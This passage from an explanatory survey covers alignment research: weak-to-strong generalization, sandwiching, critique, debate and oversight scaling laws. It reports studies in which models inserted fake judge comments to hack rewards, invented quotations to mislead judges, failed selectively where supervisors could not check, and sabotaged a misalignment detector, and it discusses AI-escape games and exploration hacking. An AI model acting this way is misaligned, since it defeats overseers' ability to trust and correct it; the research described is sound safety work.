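The proof is geometric. Suppose each possible set of predictions is a point on a plane, and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The truth lies at (3, 0) and the teacher's labels at (1, 2). Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest the labels, which is (1, 0). The squared distance from teacher to truth is 2² + 2² = 8. The misfit, which is the squared distance from student to teacher, is 4, and the student's remaining error is also 4. The student keeps the horizontal part of the teacher's error but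 loses the vertical part, which it cannot represent.

The theorem requires that the student be able to represent the truth and that it find the best available fit to the labels. The set of functions it can learn must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. Convexity holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network. If the student can only approximate the truth, or sees limited data, error terms weaken the guarantee. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, but its guarantee requires a training objective that measures the KL divergence between student and teacher in the opposite direction from usual.

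Other theory predicts larger gains in narrower settings. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in certain two-layer networks the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would then reduce the student's to a hundredth. They also identify cases in which the student gains less or nothing.

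The misfit theorem gives no guarantee for a student that disagrees with its teacher because it was badly trained, or for one that can reproduce every mistake its teacher makes. If the student in the example could also move vertically, it would land exactly on (1, 2), with no misfit and no gain. The second case is a reason to worry about human supervision, since a superhuman model could probably represent the mistakes people make.

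### When the effect appears in pretraining

If a student's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining, a barely pretrained model should not have it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of two open models that their developers had saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors had about one billion parameters, and the task was to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers. The researchers froze each copy and trained a linear output layer on top of it, using a single pass over the weak labels.

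The earliest copies performed poorly, and for Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for about the first 15. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's level and eventually leveled off, though it kept fluctuating. Because the rise was gradual, what the paper calls a phase transition is better understood as the point where the student overtook its supervisor than as a sudden jump in ability.

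The paper also offers a theory of why this happens. It represents a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly initialized model starts almost at right angles to that direction and, for the hard tasks the theory covers, fails to learn it even from correct labels. Pretraining starts the student closer to the right direction. Weak labels can then move it closer, until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of network. In simulations, weak labels also helped students that started as far as about 50 degrees away.

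The theory models pretraining as principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction in which data vary most. This leaves out much of what a language model learns. The effect can also arise without pretraining in special settings, such as the two-layer networks above, and the authors limit their claim to language models. They also found that weak-to-strong performance correlated with how easily a linear classifier could read concepts from the frozen model, which predicted performance better than pretraining loss did. Part of that correlation is unsurprising because the student was also a linear classifier on the same frozen model.

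These results support the view that better base models are easier to direct, but only up to a point. Once accuracy had levelled off, more pretraining did little to help a student still learning from the same weak supervisor. OpenAI's chess results also show that a stronger student can recover a smaller share of the performance gap.

### Passing on what a small model learned

A weak model can also help a stronger one without labelling anything. RLVR takes a lot of compute on a large model, because the model must generate many attempts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore ran RLVR on a small model and then transferred the resulting change to a larger one.

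The method uses the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty in reverse: the ratio between a model's probabilities after and before training reveals the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each request. Applied to the larger student, with α as the price of moving away from its starting point, the ideal result is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_student(y|x) × [π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)]^(1/α)

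Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of taking a useful step from 10% to 30%, and the student initially takes that step 20% of the time. With α = 1, the step's weight triples to 0.6, while the weight of the alternatives falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.7/0.9, or about 0.62. The student now takes the step 49% of the time, compared with 30% if it had copied the small model.

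The researchers tested this on AIME problems. Their small teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%.

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B are the real tests of weak-to-strong transfer because they started out better than the trained teacher. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most but started slightly behind the teacher. When R1-Distill-7B learned to imitate the teacher directly, its score fell to about 50%.

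The method also saved computing power. On 32 processors, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors, and for the same number of steps, the larger model performed better after the transfer than after its own reinforcement learning.

The signal becomes unreliable where the student's writing is unlike anything the small models would produce. In one comparison, the average score was 48.8% after training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer and 45.6% after training on the first 6,000. A higher transferred reward also did not always mean better answers.

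Feng and colleagues show that a weak model's limitations need not cap a stronger model's performance. But their weak model learned from a program that checked mathematical answers, so the original supervision was accurate, whereas people supervising a stronger model could make mistakes. If developers had trained the weak model on mistaken human judgements, the ratio would have passed those mistakes to the stronger model as part of its reward. The experiment therefore gives more reason for optimism about the cost of post-training large models than about supervising work that nobody can check.

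### Are small models a good stand-in for people?

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The first is that human errors may be easy for superhuman models to imitate. GPT-4 had no particular reason to learn how a much smaller model goes wrong, but models are pretrained to predict what people write, so they may be good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. This is how the human simulator in the diamond example passes its training.

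To see how much this could matter, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the weak model's opinion and asked the student for its own. The student could then match every label by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because a real supervisor would not write the label into the question, but it shows that good results can disappear even when the accuracy of the labels doesn't change.

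The second gap is that pretraining data already contains human-level examples of the tasks. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included many simple science questions with their answers, so weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. There would be no such examples of a superhuman ability, which might come from reinforcement learning instead and may be harder to elicit.

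The researchers tested this with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for two newer DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The DINO models trained on its labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, for PGRs of about 0.58 and 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore draw out knowledge that a model learned without labels. The test is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, since people can recognize all these objects.

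Human supervisors may also be able to judge easy cases but not hard ones. OpenAI tested this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved overall, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before the training or slightly worse, even though the training answers contained no mistakes for them to imitate.

Human supervisors have some advantages over the small models in these experiments. A small model labels each example once, but a person can take more time, ask the strong model questions or get help from other AI systems. Small models also make some mistakes that no person would make. On balance, though, both gaps named in the paper probably make the published results look too good.

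### Behaving well only where the teacher can check

A student model can behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly elsewhere, and an average score can hide this. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They first used a weak model's labels to train strong student models to prefer harmless answers, then repeated the training with a competing goal. In one version they directly rewarded the student for leaning towards the harmful answer, and in another they also trained it to be helpful.

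The competing goal made the student fail on some cases that it would otherwise have got right. The "deception score" was the share of these new failures that fell on cases known to the strong model but not to the weak one. The researchers counted a case as known to a model if, after training on correct answers, the model gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. If 30 of 100 new failures fell on cases known only to the strong model, the score would be 0.3.

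In the reward-modelling experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between the models widened, partly because a stronger model knows more that its supervisor does not, but they rose faster than this extra knowledge did. Passing the labels through an intermediate model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Training the student only on correct, confident labels did not help.

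The results can be explained without assuming that the strong model worked out what its supervisor could not see and took advantage of it, as the word "deception" suggests. Where the weak model is unsure, its labels are close to 50% and barely push the strong model in either direction, so even a small competing reward can outweigh them. Removing those labels leaves no push, which would explain why the filter failed. The paper acknowledges that similar results without a competing goal are ambiguous, since they may only reflect the weak model's wrong labels.

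The pattern is dangerous even without intent to deceive. Post-training gives a model many goals, and some of them conflict. If the resulting failures are concentrated in the areas supervisors understand least, supervisors would not find them by checking more of the work they do understand.

### What a high PGR would show

A high PGR across many unfamiliar tasks, including some where the supervisor's errors were easy to copy, would be good evidence that training draws out knowledge a model already has. It would also count against the fear that models generally learn to report what their supervisors believe. Developers could then be more confident using weak labels to train, for example, a classifier that looks for security flaws in code.

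Nobody can calculate PGR for a task that no person can do or check, because it requires correct answers both to score the student and to train the ceiling model. Developers would have to measure it on tasks with known answers and assume that the result carries over. A model that behaved well only where people could check its work would score as highly on those tasks as an honest one.

The measured ceiling can also be too low, which makes weak supervision look better than it was. This can happen because of poor elicitation or because the strong model held back its ability. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75, and the strong model could reach 90 with perfect training. The true PGR is 0.5. If the strong model reaches only 80 when developers train it on correct answers, they will calculate a PGR of 0.75.

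Even an accurate PGR is an average, so it doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. Claude agents later reached 0.97 in an experiment of this kind. With a weak score of 60% and a ceiling of 90%, that would mean 89.1% accuracy, or nine fewer correct answers per thousand than the ceiling. Those nine errors might be harmless if they were random, but they could do harm if they were security flaws approved in code that controls other AI systems.

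PGR also measures performance on fixed examples. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences but did not train another model against them, so they did not test for over-optimization. They also assumed that base models do not begin with hidden long-term goals. If that assumption were false, a model could achieve a high PGR because it had its own reasons to perform well during training.

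## Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to reduce a supervisor's mistakes by helping a weaker judge evaluate work it could not evaluate unaided. Most of that help comes from AI systems, which may themselves be unreliable. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers instead accept the supervisor's mistakes and hope that the strong model will not learn them.

An oversight method works if the assisted judge does better than both the unassisted judge and the model alone. The comparison with the model is needed because a judge who merely repeated a strong model's answers would also improve on his own score, without catching any of the model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that these methods usually exploit some structure in the problem. For example, the problem may split into parts, or its answers may be easier to check than to find.

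### Sandwiching

Researchers have no known correct answers for checking superhuman work, so in 2021 Cotra proposed a substitute test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of specialized exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

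| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, estimated | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants did better in both comparisons, closing 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Participants learned to ask for separate facts before asking the full question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could look up in the stories.

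The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also excluded one of the five people in each group for doing too well without help. On the MMLU questions where the participants' combined vote had the highest confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time, and real overseers would have no answer key to reveal those errors.

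*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design from exam questions to software requirements. Users work with a model on a requirements document, but lack the software expertise to specify what they want or check the result. An expert who took no part in writing the document then evaluates it.

### Critique

The simplest way to help a supervisor is to have a model point out flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize. Critique therefore keeps up with stronger models only if the ability to find flaws grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

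A critic can be weaker than the model it criticizes, since pointing out a missing case may be enough. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. On 60 AIME problems, the strong model solved 43 on its first attempt and 45 after revision, although the critic could solve only 24 itself. The gain of two problems is too small to be strong evidence that the criticism helped.

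The gains were larger on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. With 16 attempts, the share of tasks that the strong model completed at least once rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. It still reached 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so most of the IFEval gain probably came from having a second try. The content of the critiques mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ordinary critiques raised the score from 83.8% to 90.4%, while the harmful ones lowered it slightly to 83.3%.

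Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it had after reading one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On other GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. However, they used an answer key to select only critiques that had led to a correct revised answer for training. People supervising a superhuman model would need some other way to tell a helpful critique from a misleading one.

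### Splitting a task into parts

A person who cannot answer a question may still be able to break it into easier ones and combine the answers. Amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses this approach. The model answers the smaller questions, the person combines the results, and developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions. Because human time is scarce, developers also train models to imitate how people split questions and combine answers. If each question splits in two, twenty levels of splitting produce about a million questions, enough for one about each line of a million-line program.

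Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea for evaluation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes reward models as giving feedback to other models, with increasingly capable reward models helping to train increasingly powerful systems. For the million-line program, people might first train one assistant to summarize functions and another to look for security flaws, since they can judge both jobs on short pieces of code. These assistants could then help them judge a model that writes whole programs.

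Both methods can accumulate errors, as in the fifty-step argument described earlier. Some flaws also appear only when the parts are combined, as when two functions are each secure alone but insecure together. Someone also has to find a useful way to split the problem, which may be too hard for a person. In debate, the models do this instead.

### A debate over one false step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on a zero-sum debate game. Two copies of a model each answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and reinforcement learning trains both to win. After training, developers can use the model's answers without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

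Suppose Alice defends a 400-page proof with one false step, and the judge cannot follow the proof. Bob claims that the first error is on page 212, where the proof divides both sides of an equation by a − b. Alice replies that this is ordinary algebra. Bob points out that the proof set a equal to b on page 180, so the step on page 212 divides by zero. Alice answers that the assumption applied only to a special case, which ended on page 195. Bob then quotes a line from page 211 that still assumes that a equals b. The judge can award Bob the win after reading a few lines, without understanding what the proof is about.

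Bob has to commit to where the *first* error is. Otherwise he could attack one sound step after another until the judge made a mistake. The judge also relies on Alice to make the best available reply. If page 211 had a good explanation and Alice missed it, Bob would win with a false accusation.

If Bob can't point to the error immediately, the debaters can search for it. Alice states what the proof has established by its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half. Fourteen rounds are enough to narrow 16,000 lines to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, there is a debate in which the number of places the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

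### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can settle only questions that are quick to answer. If a model may show it a solution x, H can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If a second model may reply with y, Alice wins question q when

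there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, Alice has an answer that survives every reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

In Go with a limit on the number of turns, for example, one may have to consider an astronomical number of possible games to prove who wins from a given position. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

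The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake and follows a procedure suited to the problem. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters or that a person could be such a judge, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power with debates in which the honest side can win using a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more.

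### Obfuscated arguments

A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find a flaw that he knows must exist. In an obfuscated argument, a false claim rests on many smaller claims, at least one of which is false, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. Suppose Alice makes such an argument from 100 smaller claims, one of which is false. If Bob has to pick one to challenge, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. A judge who treats his failure as proof that Alice is right will reward most false arguments of this kind, but a judge who takes Bob's word that there is a flaw will also reject sound arguments.

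*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a part whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 parts a 99% probability of being true. Alice cannot find the false part either, so she cannot show that any one of his estimates is far off. But his estimates allow for one error among the 100 parts, and her conclusion needs all of them to be true, so she fails to establish it even though Bob never found the flaw.

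Some honest arguments also fail, because Bob would give the same estimates to a sound argument that he could not distinguish from the flawed one. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that the protocol returns no answer when she has none. That is safe, but the method would be of little use if it happened on most of the questions people cared about.

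An early attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about stories, starting from a model with one billion parameters. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning finds, and say that the small scale is not the whole explanation. But before training, their estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable model would learn.

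### Does debate help the judge?

The first test of debate used handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a simple judge to recognize a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then let two debaters who could see the whole image take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, but only to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance.

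The debaters in that test could see evidence hidden from the judge, and so could those in later experiments with language models. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Weaker judges did better with debate than with consultancy, a control in which a single model argues for one answer. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy. This was encouraging because one might expect persuasive models to be better at misleading people.

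However, the debaters may have helped mostly by supplying quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story, and another 2024 study found weak or no effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A poor control can also make debate look good. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher recalls that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

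Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the control, the first model defended its solution unopposed. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

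| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. A superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge at recognizing wrong solutions, but whether the judge could check its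 objections would depend on how far the debate reduced them to things a person understands.

People's existing beliefs make judging harder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, then showed them a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that saw a consultancy session, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did correct mistaken beliefs, but the result is modest because guessing would give 50%. The percentages suggest that the debate group had about 92 people, and at that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

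The study also tested whether a debate on one subject improved people's answers to related questions. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change could easily have been due to chance. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion that several judges might do better than one. AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

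### How oversight scales

An oversight method that works today might fail when the gap between judge and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in both roles with the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

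1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one match in eleven. For each game, the researchers estimated how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, measured by ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

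| Game | The Guard's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. The trend within Debate is more encouraging. On most question sets, judges improved with general ability, while debaters hardly became better at defeating them. In the code game, stronger attackers gained more than stronger defenders, mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

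The predictions can be applied to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the final Houdini is 1,200 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 600 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. The best plan has seven steps and succeeds 83% of the time. With more steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

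If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps lower the chance of success. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a trusted model that had learned to hide a flaw could pass it on, and every later step would then start from a false assumption. The numbers are not estimates of real-world risk, since the games are simple and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to.

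### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train its debaters, against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

The best evidence so far on debate in reinforcement learning comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it, and learned from both roles. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, for example, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct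 answers only to measure progress.

In the control, Alice wrote solutions for the same judge without a critic. She soon learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% in the control and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

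Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward when Alice lost, so it learned to object almost every time. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at length. The researchers concluded that a critic will probably learn to fool current judges unless developers constrain it. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped Bob from winning this way but left less room to explain a subtle error.

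With a weaker judge, whose reasoning was turned off, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In a separate 2026 study, Wells and colleagues also found that solutions improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

Debate can therefore improve a model's answers without making its arguments honest. This is a worry for superalignment because the same model played Alice and Bob, and it earned rewards for misleading critiques as well as correct solutions. Mathematics is also a favourable subject because the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit on open-ended research, where a wrong but persuasive argument would be harder to expose.

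### What debate needs besides itself

Even a good debate protocol would be only one part of an argument that a model is safe. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at AISI, worked out what else the argument would need by sketching a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company, which might sabotage its work by reporting false results. To show that it will not do serious harm, the company would have to defend four claims:

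1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well is honest in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

In the paper's view, no one could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Its sketch is useful because it shows what is missing.

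The claim about near-optimal play requires enough exploration. A model could protect a lie by never trying the counterargument that would expose it, because training can't reinforce an argument the model never makes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If he soon starts winning many more debates, he had probably been missing good arguments. Training can also fall short without sabotage. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob stopped improving early, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on correct answers.

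Debate can reduce a question to smaller ones, but the claim about honesty still requires people, or models trained to imitate them, to judge those smaller questions correctly. Debaters could exploit a systematic bias in the judging, so Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements and consider only technical ones about AI research. Even for these technical questions, the claim requires a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

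The agent must also keep behaving well after its initial training, when it meets new kinds of work. The sketch proposes continuing to train the agent through debate, so that developers can correct new errors before many accumulate. This approach is suitable only where the possible damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next correction, is acceptably small. If a bad decision could cost at most $1,000 and corrections arrive every 200 decisions, losses between corrections could total at most $200,000.

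The proposed setting keeps that number low. One copy of the agent answers questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and starts afresh. An agent that could do irreversible harm with a single action would need a stronger argument, because an error rate of one in 10,000 would offer little protection if the agent could choose which answer to get wrong.

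## Safety post-training

Better oversight gives developers a more accurate training signal, but they still have to decide what to train for. Before release, a capable model needs to follow the right people's instructions, refuse to help with serious harm, report honestly on its own work and accept correction. It also needs to do these things in situations its developers never thought of.

### What capability training leaves out

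In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A model with goal alignment tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, which includes working out what they meant and whose instructions take priority. A model with value alignment holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions conflict, the situation is new, or someone tries to mislead it. Capability training supplies some goal alignment, because a model that misunderstands its task usually fails. It supplies much less value alignment. For example, if a program checks only whether a bug is gone, a model that deletes a customer's records while fixing the bug earns the same reward as one that doesn't.

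Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined which safety properties improve as models become more capable. They gave each of 24 base models and 22 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on standard benchmarks, then correlated that score with performance on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean a more capable model always did better on safety, and −1 that it always did worse.

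| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model understands moral judgements | Chat | 0.80 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Harmful requests fail | Base | −0.51 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Harmful requests fail | Chat | 0.08 |
| WMDP | The model lacks knowledge useful for weapons | Chat | −0.86 |

More capable models understood ethics better but also knew more about weapons. Harmful requests succeeded more often with more capable base models, perhaps partly because weaker ones could not produce a usable answer. Post-training removed that trend but did not make capable models safer than weak ones. The models are old, and the correlations depend on which models the researchers chose. Still, the results fit the distinction Kim and colleagues drew between knowing what is right and acting on it.

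### When cheating spreads

Training for capability can also make a model's conduct worse. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of natural emergent misalignment, in which a model that learned one kind of bad behaviour in training began to misbehave in other ways. Training rewarded the model for reward hacking, or cheating, on programming tasks, and The Decoder reports that it also began to sabotage and lie. When it worked on a tool for detecting misalignment, it produced a weaker one, probably to avoid being caught.

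Anthropic then tried to repair the model with RLHF. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when programming. Such a partial repair is easy to mistake for a full one. If 95% of tests are conversations and the rest are programming tasks, a model that misbehaves in 30% of the programming tasks and never in conversation will misbehave in only 1.5% of tests overall.

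Because developers cannot block every reward hack, Anthropic also tried inoculation prompts, which are instructions used during training to tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still hack, but it is less likely to learn sabotage as a result. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage more likely when the model learned to hack anyway.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Imagine that training has to settle whether the model is playing a decent character or an unscrupulous one, and that the unscrupulous one starts with a probability of 10%. It cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions are, while the decent character's behaviour depends on them. After one instance of cheating, the probability of the unscrupulous character is

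(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × c)

where c is how often the decent character cheats. With no instruction, c might be 1%, and the probability rises to 91%. If the instructions forbid cheating, c might be 0.1%, and it rises to 99%. If they allow cheating, c might be 80%, and it stays at 11%, because the cheating now looks like obedience. Real models do not literally perform this calculation, but it gives the right direction for each change in the instructions.

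A separate study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists some limits of the method. Researchers can choose a prompt by measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour, but this is only a noisy guide to how well the prompt will work. Training for more passes over the data sometimes weakened the effect. Inoculation limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward, so the resulting model is still practised at cheating.

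### Training from written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. Suppose a user asks how to read his partner's private messages, and the model starts to explain. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The developers show the model its answer and one of the principles, such as respect for privacy, and ask it to criticize the answer.
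2. The model rewrites the answer in light of its criticism. It might now decline and offer advice about trust in the relationship.
3. The developers train the model on many such rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI judge picks the one that better follows a principle.
5. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

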